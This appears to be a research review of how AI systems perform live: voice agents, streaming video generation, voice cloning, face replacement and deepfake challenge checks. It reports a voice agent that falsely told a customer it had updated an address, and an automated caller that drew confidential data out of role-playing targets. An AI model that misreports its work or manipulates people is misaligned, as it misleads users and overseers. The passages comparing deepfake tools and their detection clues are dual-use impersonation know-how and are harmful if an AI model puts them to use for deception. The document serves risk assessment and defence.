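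Even so, the tasks themselves explain much of the variation. A transcriber rarely needs to hear more than the next few words, and it doesn't have to decide whether to speak because it writes down everything. A translator may have to wait for the end of a sentence, but it also has to translate every sentence. Both can recover most of their offline accuracy with a delay of a few seconds, which is acceptable for subtitles. A video assistant may need to remember something from minutes ago or wait for an event that never happens, and it should say nothing for most of that time. Rankings change because a test with questions about finished clips doesn't measure whether a model stays silent when it should.

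Offline accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a model could transcribe or translate intercepted calls as they happen, provided that the test audio is as noisy as the real calls. It is a much weaker guide to how well a model could carry out automated surveillance. Song and colleagues warn that an instruction such as "tell me when a person appears" could serve that purpose, though a system that constantly raises false alarms would be of limited use. But their results suggest that a simple filter could help. In the traffic-light video, 95 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 100 unnecessary replies were repetitions, and a filter could remove many of those without any change to the model.

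## Voice assistants compared with text models

Besides transcribing speech, a voice assistant has to work out what the caller wants, look things up, decide what to do and start speaking, ideally within about a second. In 2025, voice models solved far fewer hard problems than text models. By late 2026, the best voice systems came close to GPT-5's earlier text score on one set of customer-service tasks. Much of the 2025 gap came from comparing text models that reasoned at length with voice models that hardly reasoned.

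### Three designs

The oldest design, the cascade, is a chain of three models. A speech recogniser transcribes the caller, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. The delays of all three add up, and the text model never receives the caller's tone of voice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and its responses were slow and stilted.

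A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, which avoids two of the hand-overs, but it still has to wait for the caller to finish. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), by two OpenAI engineers, describes the small "turn detector" that decides when the caller has finished. The assistant cuts the caller off if the detector decides too early and seems sluggish if it decides too late. The large model starts work only after the detector has decided, so any reasoning it does before speaking adds to the silence.

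The newest design combines a full-duplex voice model with delegation of hard questions to a slower text model. The voice model decides many times per second whether to talk, wait or interrupt, so it needs no turn detector. When it delegates a question, the caller still hears something quickly but has to wait for the text model's answer.

### Mathematics by voice in 2025

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, or VERA, turned 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks into speech. AI models reworded the questions so that they could be read aloud, for example by writing out symbols as words, and a speech synthesiser read them. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the systems, including LiveAnswer, a cascade that the researchers built themselves:

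| Task | GPT-5, text | GPT-4o, text | GPT-realtime, voice | LiveAnswer, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 74.8% | 10.4% | 6.1% | 59.1% |
| Hard-to-find facts on the web | 12.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 13.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.2% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 31.7% |
| Details in a long document | 80.8% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Factual recall | 48.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Average | 51.7% | 16.5% | 11.3% | 27.0% |
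| Time to first response | 4.5 s | 1.0 s | 2.7 s | 10.5 s |

GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model at the time, scored 69 points lower than GPT-5 in mathematics and 21 points lower in factual recall. It retained 8% of GPT-5's score in mathematics and 57% in factual recall. This fits the idea that voice models fall furthest behind text models on problems that take many steps, because they have to start speaking before they have worked out the answer.

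GPT-5 solved 86 of the 115 mathematics problems, GPT-4o solved 12 and GPT-realtime solved 7. GPT-4o is also a text model, but it is older and does not reason at length before answering. Its low score suggests that most of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime may come from differences other than voice. GPT-5 and GPT-4o could also search the web, while GPT-realtime could not.

Google's models are better matched, since both could search. The text version of Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 39.6% and the audio version 10.3%. However, the text version took 27 seconds to start responding and the audio version took 0.9 seconds, so the text version probably reasoned much more.

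Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not "a controlled experiment designed to prove causality", because the commercial systems differ in design and training. They still conclude that more thinking time would not close the gap, based on results from a voice model called Audio Flamingo 3. Its thinking mode raised its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, while its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. But Audio Flamingo 3 solved no mathematics problems in either mode, so its results are weak evidence about whether a stronger model would benefit.

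LiveAnswer is a better test because it uses GPT-5 to reason. A second model, Llama 3.3, shortens GPT-5's reasoning so that it can be spoken aloud. In mathematics, LiveAnswer scored 59.1%, which was 16 points below GPT-5 in text but 53 points above GPT-realtime. Lin and colleagues attribute the remaining loss largely to Llama, which introduced contradictions when it summarised GPT-5's work. LiveAnswer failed almost completely on long documents, where the answer had to match a passage exactly.

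This product comparison shows that a voice system can keep most of a text model's mathematical ability, though not at conversational speed. The caller waited an average of 10.5 seconds for the first sound, and speech recognition took 9.7 of those seconds. Lin and colleagues suggest using a streaming recogniser. Voxtral Realtime, for example, produces reasonably accurate transcripts with a delay of about half a second. The complete reasoning and speech took another 63 seconds, which faster recognition would not shorten.

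### Lost reasoning and lost hearing

Customer-service calls are closer to what companies use voice agents for. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. In one call, a simulated customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, follow the company's rules and change the right records. A program then checks the final state of the database. Sierra, which developed the benchmark, says in its post *τ-voice* that the tasks, tools, policies and grading are identical to those in the text version.

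GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio. The clean calls had telephone sound quality but no background noise, and the callers had American accents and never interrupted. The realistic calls added noise, dropouts, other accents, interruptions, coughs and remarks to people nearby.

Ray and colleagues also give text scores for GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length. Since OpenAI made both text models and one of the voice agents, its scores give a rough breakdown of the loss:

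| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI voice agent, clean | OpenAI voice agent, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 76% | 71% | 45% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 48% | 40% |
| Telecom | 90% | 34% | 28% | 21% |
| Average | 85% | 54% | 49% | 35% |

The gap between the two text models accounts for 31 of the 50 points lost on average, the gap between GPT-4.1 and the voice agent with clean audio for 5, and the gap between clean and realistic audio for 14. Weaker reasoning therefore seems to account for most of the loss, though this varies by task. In telecom, 56 of the 69 points are lost between the text models, while in retail, 26 of the 36 are lost between clean and realistic audio.

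The breakdown is approximate. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4.1 and may be better in ways other than reasoning, and the voice agent is a different model from both. The 5-point difference is also small compared with the variation between runs. The best voice agent in retail scored 71% with clean audio in the main results but 68% over two runs combined. Voice agents can also outscore a non-reasoning text model, as in telecom, where xAI's voice agent scored 58% with clean audio and GPT-4.1 scored 34%.

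The measured gap between voice and text agents depends on which text model is the baseline. With realistic audio, the best voice agent is about 47 points behind GPT-5 but only 16 behind GPT-4.1. Sierra's *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* uses non-reasoning text models for its headline comparison.

To find out which features of realistic audio lowered the agents' scores, Ray and colleagues added them one at a time to the retail calls. Averaged over the three agents, accents lowered the score by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking problems by 7, and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between agents, with accents lowering the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only one. All the accents came from a speech synthesiser, so real speakers might produce different results.

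Two reviewers also examined 91 failed calls. In 43 of these, text models had solved the task but most voice agents failed it even with clean audio. The reviewers attributed 13 of the 43 failures to the agent's logic, 10 to transcription errors and 6 to things the agent made up. One agent told the customer that it had updated the address when it had not tried to. The simulated customer caused 9 of the failures, and most of the rest were calls that ran out of time.

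Transcription errors did the most harm at the start of a call. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out. If the agent can't verify the customer, it can't do anything else, however well it reasons.

### More reasoning from the same voice model

In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a speech-to-speech model with five settings for reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) says that "low" is the default. Developers can also have the model say a phrase such as "let me check that" before its main response.

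The effort setting changes how much a voice model reasons without changing the model itself. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 71.8% on the Big Bench Audio test at minimal effort and 96.6% at high effort. The average delay before it spoke rose from 1.12 to 2.33 seconds. Latent Space, an AI news service, attributes the high-effort score and both delays to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

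Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains that Big Bench Audio consists of 1,000 spoken questions on logic, navigation, counting and working out who is lying. One asks whether a person who takes 10 steps, turns around, takes 4 steps and then 6 more, and turns around again will end up at the starting point. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives these figures as of early December 2026:

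| Model | Effort | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Minimal | 71.8% | 30.8% | 1.12 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Medium | 93.3% | 37.4% | 1.22 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | High | 96.6% | 39.8% | 1.14 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Minimal | 86.8% | 38.0% | 0.97 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | High | 95.8% | 45.7% | 1.21 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Minimal | 71.3% | 26.2% | 0.96 s |
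| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | High | 96.6% | 37.7% | 2.99 s |

The leaderboard confirms both of GPT-Realtime-2's scores. High effort removed almost 90% of its errors. Extra thinking time can therefore greatly improve a voice model's reasoning, contrary to what Lin and colleagues inferred from Audio Flamingo 3.

The delay at high effort is now 1.14 seconds, about half the figure from May and almost the same as at minimal effort. The leaderboard includes no explanation for the drop. The servers may be faster, or the model may more often begin with a phrase such as "let me check that". Such a phrase would shorten the measured delay because the measurement stops at the first sound, even if that sound isn't part of the answer. A caller could therefore wait longer than 1.14 seconds for the answer.

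Higher effort helps less on τ-Voice, where it adds 8 to 12 points for the models in the table. A customer-service agent also needs to hear an email address correctly and remember to carry out every part of a request. Some of these scores come from only one or two trials per task, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Higher effort makes little difference on easy tasks. Artificial Analysis also has people hold live conversations with the models, for example to book a dental check-up or order two pizzas within a budget. GPT-Realtime-2 took the correct final action in 88.2% of these conversations at minimal effort and 89.8% at high effort. People's preferences between models also barely changed with the effort setting, even for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which took three times as long to start speaking at high effort.

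### GPT-Live and its text model

OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, delegates hard questions instead of having the voice model do all the reasoning. At launch, it passed them to GPT-5.5. Uberti and Malkani explain how the two models work together:

1. When a conversation begins, the server starts a session for the text model and loads the conversation's initial context, so that the text model is ready before the first question reaches it.
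2. If the voice model decides that a question needs a search, a tool or longer reasoning, it sends a request along a path that is separate from the audio.
3. The voice model keeps listening and talking while the text model works. A slow search delays the answer but does not interrupt the sound.
4. When the result arrives, the voice model works it into the conversation.

Uberti and Malkani write that the voice model can fill a short wait but "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". They therefore adjusted the text model's reasoning effort, output limits and tools to get faster results. A text model used by GPT-Live may have less time to reason than the same model in an offline test.

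*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports OpenAI's own test results. At high effort, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, scored 45.3%. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7%.

These are product comparisons between an old voice system and a new one with a much stronger model behind it. They show what users gained, but not how much of GPT-5.5's ability was lost in voice conversation. OpenAI would have to publish GPT-5.5's text scores with the same tools and effort to show that loss.

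Artificial Analysis later tested GPT-Live-1 with two other text models behind it. On τ-Voice, it scored 59.3% with Sol at low effort and 74.5% with Astra at medium effort, while the time to first audio rose only from 1.24 to 1.34 seconds. Each score comes from a single trial, and the effort level changed along with the text model, but the 15-point difference suggests that performance depends heavily on the text model.

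### Scores at the end of 2026

Other developers have caught up or moved ahead. Artificial Analysis lists these τ-Voice results:

| System | τ-Voice | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1, high effort | 82.8% | 0.80 s |
| Gemini 4 Live, high effort | 75.0% | 0.39 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium effort | 74.5% | 1.34 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 0.81 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high effort | 45.7% | 1.21 s |
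| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 0.81 s |

The OpenAI agent that Ray and colleagues tested was GPT-Realtime-1.5. It scored 35% in realistic audio, close to Artificial Analysis' 38.8%, so the newer scores are probably roughly comparable with those in the original study. Artificial Analysis has since introduced τ-Voice 2.0, which uses different tasks and callers, and its scores are not comparable. The scores above appear to come from the first version, since most of them were already on the leaderboard in November, when it listed only one version.

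Phonic 1.1 scored two points below the 85% that GPT-5 scored in text. Text models have also improved since GPT-5, so voice hasn't necessarily caught up with text. The best current text models might complete nearly all of these tasks, in which case the benchmark would be too easy to measure the remaining gap.

*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that leaves more room for improvement. It tested five voice systems in 3,825 conversations, with tasks in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, deliveries and guiding a pedestrian through a city. The best system, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded in 49.0% of attempts, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 with 43.3% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with 39.8%. The study did not include Grok Voice 3.0 or the other systems at the top of the table above. It also had no text baseline, so its scores don't measure how much performance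 the agents lose by using voice.

GPT-Realtime-2.1's success rate ranged from 20% in banking to 67% in travel. Bhosale and colleagues estimate that it would succeed at least once in three attempts on 66% of the tasks, but all three times on only 21%. Over the telephone channel, the systems misheard 17% of spoken credentials, such as account numbers, and even the best system misheard 10%.

Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic was the best system at ignoring coughs and background remarks, and its turn-taking was respectable, but it completed only 1.1% of the tasks. An evaluator who judged voice agents by how natural they seemed could badly misjudge what they can do.

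Conversations with several people are harder still. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 voice agents in groups whose members had different goals and permissions. In one scenario, a parent has to reach the airport by ten and a child wants to stop at a park. The agent has to check whether there is time and get the parent's approval. The best systems succeeded in 62% of cases without tools and 65% with them, while no model with publicly available weights reached 20%.

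*μ-Bench* also tested how much of the difficulty came from hearing. MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best tested model with public weights, succeeded in 19% of cases. Its success rate rose to 31% when the researchers separated overlapping speech and supplied information about who was speaking and what they meant. It still failed more than two-thirds of the cases, so better hearing alone would not have been enough.

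### Slow replies on a simulated clock

Voice agents may do worse on real calls than in τ-Voice and DuplexWorld, because both tests run on simulated time. The simulator advances in 200-millisecond steps, and the agent and the caller exchange that much audio in each step. Between steps, the simulator can take as long as it needs to write and synthesise the caller's next words. Simulated time makes the tests repeatable and lets researchers use a strong model as the caller.

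In DuplexWorld, an agent's computing time does not change when events in the conversation happen, so slow and fast systems get comparable calls. The result of an account lookup arrives at the next step, whereas a real database might take several seconds. τ-Voice also returns tool results instantly, and its callers are more patient than real ones. Both studies measure turn-taking, and τ-Voice reports how quickly agents respond, but an awkward pause does not lower the task score.

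The pedestrian tasks in DuplexWorld come closer to real-time conditions. The agent has a map but doesn't know which way the pedestrian is facing, and the pedestrian can keep walking while the agent talks. An instruction to turn left may be wrong by the time the agent has finished saying it. Each walk has a limit of 20 simulated minutes. With realistic audio, 104 of the 110 walks that missed their destination ran out of time, and six ended in the wrong place. Long conversations count toward the time limit, but the computing time behind the agent's replies does not.

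Simulated time could give delegation an unfair advantage, because delegation's main drawback is the wait for the text model. τ-Voice 2.0 partly addresses this by having the simulated caller generate speech in real time, but only when testing GPT-Live-1. GPT-Live-1 also gets extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool use to its text model. Because of these two differences, its scores are not strictly comparable with those of other models.

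The live conversations that Artificial Analysis organises avoid the problem because the participants experience every delay. But they test simple errands, on which the best systems already succeed about 95% of the time. A long wait for the answer to a hard question might matter much more to a customer in a dispute or the target of a scam call.

### What remains of the gap

If both models reason little and the audio is clean, the difference between text and voice is small. In τ-Voice, OpenAI's voice agent scored 5 points below GPT-4.1 on average, and the difference was 5 or 6 points in each of the three groups of tasks. In VERA, GPT-realtime also averaged 5 points below GPT-4o, although GPT-4o could search the web. This agreement may be a coincidence, since neither study compares a voice model with its exact text counterpart.

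The loss was larger when a strong reasoning model had to work through a voice system. LiveAnswer, which used GPT-5 for reasoning, lost 16 points in mathematics in 2025, mostly because another model had to put GPT-5's results into spoken words. A better-designed system might lose much less. GPT-Live's results suggest this, but the remaining loss can't be measured without text scores for the model behind it.

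Poor audio also lowers performance, and reasoning only partly makes up for it. An agent can ask a caller to repeat an account number, but it can't work out a digit it misheard. A text model would have the same difficulty with a bad transcript, so this loss comes from using speech, not from having to answer quickly.

None of these studies isolates the effect of time pressure. To do that, researchers would have to give one model the same spoken questions at the same effort, once with callers who wait indefinitely and once with callers who interrupt or hang up when the answer takes too long. Until someone does this, the 69-point gap in VERA is poor evidence of how much live conversation lowers a model's performance, and the 5-point gaps are only a rough estimate of the difference that remains when neither model has much time to think.

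## Generating video and cloned voices live

Unlike a voice assistant, a model that generates video or changes a speaker's voice leaves a person to decide what to say, so live use can worsen only its picture quality, smoothness or likeness. Researchers have removed most of this loss for video clips of a few seconds since 2024. Longer videos still deteriorate, and live face fakes still break down during some movements.

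### Why an offline video generator cannot run live

Most video generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps until a video remains. An offline generator refines all the frames together at each step, adjusting each one to fit the others. If a ball lands in a basket at the end of the clip, the model adjusts the throw at the beginning to match. The first frame is therefore not ready until the last one is. The model also can't respond to a user who changes the instructions halfway through.

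In *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) converted their offline video model into a streaming model, CausVid. The offline model took 219 seconds to make a ten-second video on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip, while CausVid showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds.

### From offline teacher to streaming student

The conversion begins by restricting each frame to the past. CausVid works in chunks of five compressed frames, which expand into 16 ordinary ones. Frame *i* can use frame *j* only if

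⌊j / k⌋ ≤ ⌊i / k⌋

where *k* is the chunk size and the brackets mean rounding down. With *k* = 5, and counting from 0, frame 7 can use frames 0 to 9 but not frame 10. This step on its own lowers quality. When Yin and colleagues retrained the offline model this way and changed nothing else, its score for the quality of individual frames fell from 62.7 to 60.1, and the picture got worse as the video went on.

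The restricted model is still slow, so the researchers train a student that needs four refinement steps instead of 50. The student generates a video, and the researchers add noise to it. The offline teacher then estimates how to turn the noisy version into a video like its own, while a second network estimates how to turn it into a video like the student's current ones. The researchers use the difference between the two estimates to update the student. The teacher can use all the frames during this training, even though the student can't. A student trained this way scored 64.4 for frame quality, compared with 61.7 for one whose teacher saw only past frames.

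Storing earlier computations also saves time. A finished chunk no longer changes, so the model can process it once and cache the result, whereas an offline generator changes all its frames at every step. In long videos, the cache drops the oldest frames as new ones arrive. *Self Forcing* (2025) reports that its model generated ten-second videos at 16.1 frames per second with this method, compared with 4.6 when it had to recompute the cache each time.

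*Self Forcing* also trains the student on its own output. CausVid's student trains on earlier frames from real videos with noise added, but in use it has to continue from its own frames, which contain small errors, and each new chunk adds more. *Self Forcing* has the student generate whole clips during training and grades each complete clip, so the student learns to continue from flawed frames.

The benefit was clearest when the model generated one compressed frame at a time, which gives errors more chances to build up. On VBench, a set of 16 automatic measures of picture quality, motion and how well the video matches the instructions, CausVid's method scored 82.8 when generating chunks of frames and 80.6 when generating single frames. *Self Forcing* scored 84.3 in both cases.

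### Scores on short clips

CausVid equalled or slightly beat its teacher on all three main quality measures, and people who compared their videos rated the two about equally. Yin and colleagues note that CausVid's videos flickered more and were less varied. CausVid also fell just short of real time. It generates 9.4 frames per second for video that plays at 12, so a 1.3-second chunk takes 1.7 seconds to make.

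*Self Forcing* started from Wan2.1, an offline model with 1.3 billion parameters that makes five-second clips at 16 frames per second. It also tested a version of CausVid that started from the same model. All speeds are for one H100:

| Model | Delay before first frames | Frames per second | VBench total | Picture quality | Match with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, offline | 103 s | 0.78 | 84.26 | 85.30 | 80.09 |
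| CausVid | 0.69 s | 17.0 | 81.20 | 84.05 | 69.80 |
| Self Forcing, chunks | 0.69 s | 17.0 | 84.31 | 85.07 | 81.28 |
| Self Forcing, single frames | 0.45 s | 8.9 | 84.26 | 85.25 | 80.30 |

CausVid's ability to follow instructions declined much more than its picture quality. *Self Forcing* matched the offline model, though only its chunk-by-chunk version generates frames faster than the video plays.

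The table compares different models, and the live versions had an advantage because they learned from a 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, which is much larger than the offline model. The larger teacher explains little of the result, however, since a version that learned from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with a somewhat different training method, scored 84.07, only 0.19 points below the offline score (99.8% retention). The table does not show how much of the 14-billion-parameter model's quality the small live model retains.

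### Longer videos

CausVid's scores fell slightly when it made 30-second videos, three times the length of its training clips. Frame quality dropped from 64.4 to 63.4, and the match with the instructions dropped from 30.1 to 28.9. Yin and colleagues did not test the teacher at this length, so there is no offline score for comparison. A 14-minute example was slightly overexposed, and they acknowledge that quality declines in extremely long videos. *Self Forcing* reports the same problem in videos much longer than its training clips.

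One reason is that the training clips are short. *LongForcing* (2026) notes that *Self Forcing* corrects the student only within a short window, so an error that takes a minute to become visible never appears in training. Newer systems can run for minutes but still learn from windows of a few seconds, according to *Reference Forcing* (2026). Many keep the opening frames in memory as a fixed anchor, but *AAD-1* (2026), whose model generates each frame in a single step, notes that errors can still compound. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), colours shift and images blur even in models that train on their own output, so the mismatch between training and use can't be the only cause.

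Researchers have also reconsidered the teacher, because one that sees every frame evaluates the student using information the student doesn't have. *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026) describes a method called Causal Forcing, which starts the student from a teacher that sees only the past, and a successor that cut generation to one or two steps per frame. *Context-Matched Distillation* (2026) uses a past-only teacher throughout. Yin and colleagues had found that such a teacher worked less well, but theirs accumulated severe errors and passed them on to the student.

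*Analyzing and Improving FlowMap Distillation of Autoregressive Video Models* (2026) shows why short and long tests need separate scores. On five-second clips, its four-step students matched streaming models that had learned from 14-billion-parameter teachers. In 30-second videos, the students' picture quality drifted less from start to end than that of earlier models when they had one teacher, but more when they had the other. The students that drifted more also produced videos with more movement, so a low drift score may partly reflect a video in which little happens.

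### Live voice conversion

Voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's while keeping the words. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *X-VC*, ran the same models on finished recordings and on a live stream, which makes this a clock comparison. A speaker-recognition model scored likeness, where 1 is a perfect match, and another model predicted how natural listeners would find the speech, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the results for English:

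| System | Setting | Likeness | Word error rate | Predicted naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VC | Offline | 0.63 | 2.83% | 3.31 |
| X-VC | Live | 0.62 | 3.14% | 3.07 |
| Seed-VC (smallest version) | Offline | 0.41 | 2.24% | 3.67 |
| Seed-VC (smallest version) | Live | 0.40 | 3.31% | 2.97 |

Likeness hardly changes because both systems learn the target's voice from a recording beforehand, and only the words arrive live. Clarity and naturalness decline more, especially with Seed-VC. X-VC's total delay was about 300 milliseconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. It needs 240 milliseconds of speech before it can produce output, including 100 milliseconds of look-ahead, and takes another 58 milliseconds to compute it. In a small listening test, 15 people rated the likeness of its English output 3.98 out of 5.

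Other systems need even less time or simpler hardware. *MeanVC* (2025) reports a delay of 212 milliseconds on one processor core, without a graphics chip. *Zero-VC* (2026) uses no look-ahead and still scored higher for likeness than the openly available offline systems in its tests. Its stated delay of 20 milliseconds excludes computing time.

Accent and emotion are harder to convert live because they are expressed across several words. *StyleStream 2.0* (2026), which converts both along with the voice, did better on every measure as its audio chunks grew from 160 to 600 milliseconds. Its standard setting has a delay of 521 milliseconds on an RTX 4060, another consumer card.

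Look-ahead also improves cloned voices that read out text. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), increasing the look-ahead from a quarter of a second to one second cut the word error rate from 11.2% to 7.8%, but adding another second cut it only to 7.3%. Voxtral Realtime's transcripts showed the same pattern.

### Live face replacement

Face replacement puts one person's face on another person in a video. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a live system, StreamingSwap, and compares it with several others on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. A recognition model again scores likeness, and a lower pose error means the head follows the original movement more closely.

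| System | How it works | Likeness | Pose error | Frames per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamID-V | Offline, many frames together | 0.734 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 44.9 s |
| StreamingSwap | Live, in chunks | 0.577 | 5.4 | 21.2 | 1.8 s |
| InSwapper | One frame at a time | 0.735 | 6.1 | 28.6 | 0.05 s |

StreamingSwap's likeness score is 79% of DreamID-V's, but live operation probably didn't cause the drop. Luo and colleagues built StreamingSwap from DreamID-V in two phases. The model scored 0.573 after the first phase, when it still worked offline, and 0.577 after the second, which made it a streaming model. The drop therefore came in the first phase, when the training and settings changed.

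InSwapper combines the highest likeness with the shortest delay, so a live fake does not need a slow video generator. It processes each frame separately, which can cause flicker, and Luo and colleagues found its results less realistic in the examples they show. They also warn that a face swap can score high on likeness and still look unrealistic. DreamID-V, for instance, visibly changed the lighting and head position. InSwapper also builds its faces with the same recognition model that *ALADDIN* (2026) uses to score likeness, which could inflate InSwapper's score.

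Live face replacement avoids much of the deterioration that affects long generated videos. StreamingSwap scored 0.577 for likeness on short videos and 0.576 on long ones, and it stayed stable for up to ten minutes. The camera supplies a real head, movement and background in every frame, so the output is less likely to drift. An evaluator who judged the risk of live impersonation by how well models generate long videos from scratch would underestimate that risk.

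### From quality scores to deception

Tests with people suggest that many fakes can already pass as real. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes two experiments. In one, listeners spotted 73% of fake speech. In the other, listeners were correct about 60% of the time and mistook a clone for the real speaker in about 80% of comparisons. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than guessing. They relied on hesitations and emotion, which current synthetic voices can imitate. For video, participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) recognised 72% of the fakes and 79% of the real clips, and were equally confident about both.

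All of these tests used recordings, and none compared live fakes with prepared ones, so they can't show how much easier a live fake is to detect. They may overstate how well people detect fakes on calls, because participants knew that some of the clips were fake, whereas someone answering the phone usually isn't looking for a fake. They may also understate it, because participants couldn't ask a recording a question that only the real person could answer, and often didn't know the voice as well as a relative would.

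Automatic scores are even less direct evidence of whether a system could deceive someone on a call. They are averages, and a one-second glitch in a ten-minute call affects less than 0.2% of the frames but may be enough to give the caller away. VBench doesn't measure whether a video resembles a particular person, though likeness may not matter if the victim has never met the person the caller claims to be. The scores are more useful for ruling a system out. A voice converter that garbles every tenth word or takes 45 seconds to respond would be of little use on a call, but a system with good scores for clarity, delay and likeness might still fail to deceive anyone.

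### Asking the caller to turn sideways

A prepared fake can look perfect because its maker can redo the bad frames, but it can't respond to an unexpected request. Responding requires a live fake, which has to generate any unusual view immediately. Challenge-response checks exploit this by asking the caller to turn sideways, cover part of the face or press a finger into a cheek. *DF-Captcha* (2022), an early proposal, argues that defenders have the advantage because new challenges are easier to invent than better fakes. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) applies the idea to voice calls. It also checks that the caller performs the task and that the voice stays the same, so that the caller can't just switch the fake off briefly.

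For *GOTCHA*, Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) filmed 47 people performing eight challenges and used three programs to give each person the others' faces. Viewers rated how fake a sample of the videos looked. Their ratings had an AUC (the chance that a random fake is rated more fake than a random real video) of 0.886, where guessing would give 0.5. A detector the researchers trained scored 0.801, while two existing detectors for offline use scored 0.50 and 0.54.

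Covering the face with a hand exposed the fakes best, often because the hand disappeared behind the false face. A better-prepared fake resisted this challenge, but a sequence of four challenges still exposed it. Its program had trained for about three weeks on varied footage and had a component that separated the face from objects in front of it. But the programs in this study altered finished recordings, so the results don't include the delays of a live call.

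*PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) found that people identified fake voices with 72.6% accuracy when callers had to perform audio challenges, and with 84.5% accuracy when the listeners also had a machine's assessment.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested video challenges in 108 live sessions, 72 of them with fakes from two publicly available face-replacement programs. Each session began with two seconds of holding still, followed by five to nine random requests. An automatic detector that had not trained on either program produced these AUCs:

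| Request | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two requests at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Firc and colleagues found that covering the face, the best challenge in *GOTCHA*, made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than holding still did. This is probably because they ran FaceFusion with a mask that keeps hands visible in front of the face, but they did not repeat the test without it. The test had only six participants, and this was the only difference from holding still that was clearly larger than chance variation, without correcting for the number of comparisons.

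Over whole sessions, the requests raised the AUC from 0.878 to 0.988. Some of this gain may come from the extra footage, because the detector had only two seconds of each person holding still. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to record people holding still for as long as the requests took.

Response time also helped separate real from fake sessions, with an AUC of 0.732 on its own. Genuine users typically completed a request in 3.1 seconds, compared with 3.6 for FaceFusion and 4.0 for DeepFaceLive. Response time worked best when the caller had to cover part of the face. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) proposes a check on eye responses that also uses the delay from live rendering as a sign of a fake.

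Faster models may not remove this clue. FaceFusion used InSwapper, which took 0.05 seconds per frame in Luo and colleagues' tests, yet people using FaceFusion needed half a second longer than genuine users. Most of the extra time probably comes from the rest of the software or from gestures that the checking program was slow to recognise. An attacker could reduce these delays without a better model.

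Firc and colleagues' complete system missed two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. If one caller in 1,000 were fake, a system with these error rates would turn away more than 100 genuine callers for each fake it stopped. A bank opening accounts by video could offer the rejected callers a second check, but few people would put up with a second check on everyday calls.

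## Trials with people: persuasion and scam calls

An AI caller can do harm only if the person on the line does what it wants, such as reading out a password. Quality scores can't measure how people will respond, so researchers have run trials with people. In typed conversations, AI models changed opinions more than champion debaters did. In live phone calls, an automated caller got half of its role-playing targets to reveal confidential data. It is still unclear how much more or less influence the same model would have by voice than by text.

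### Scams with a willing victim

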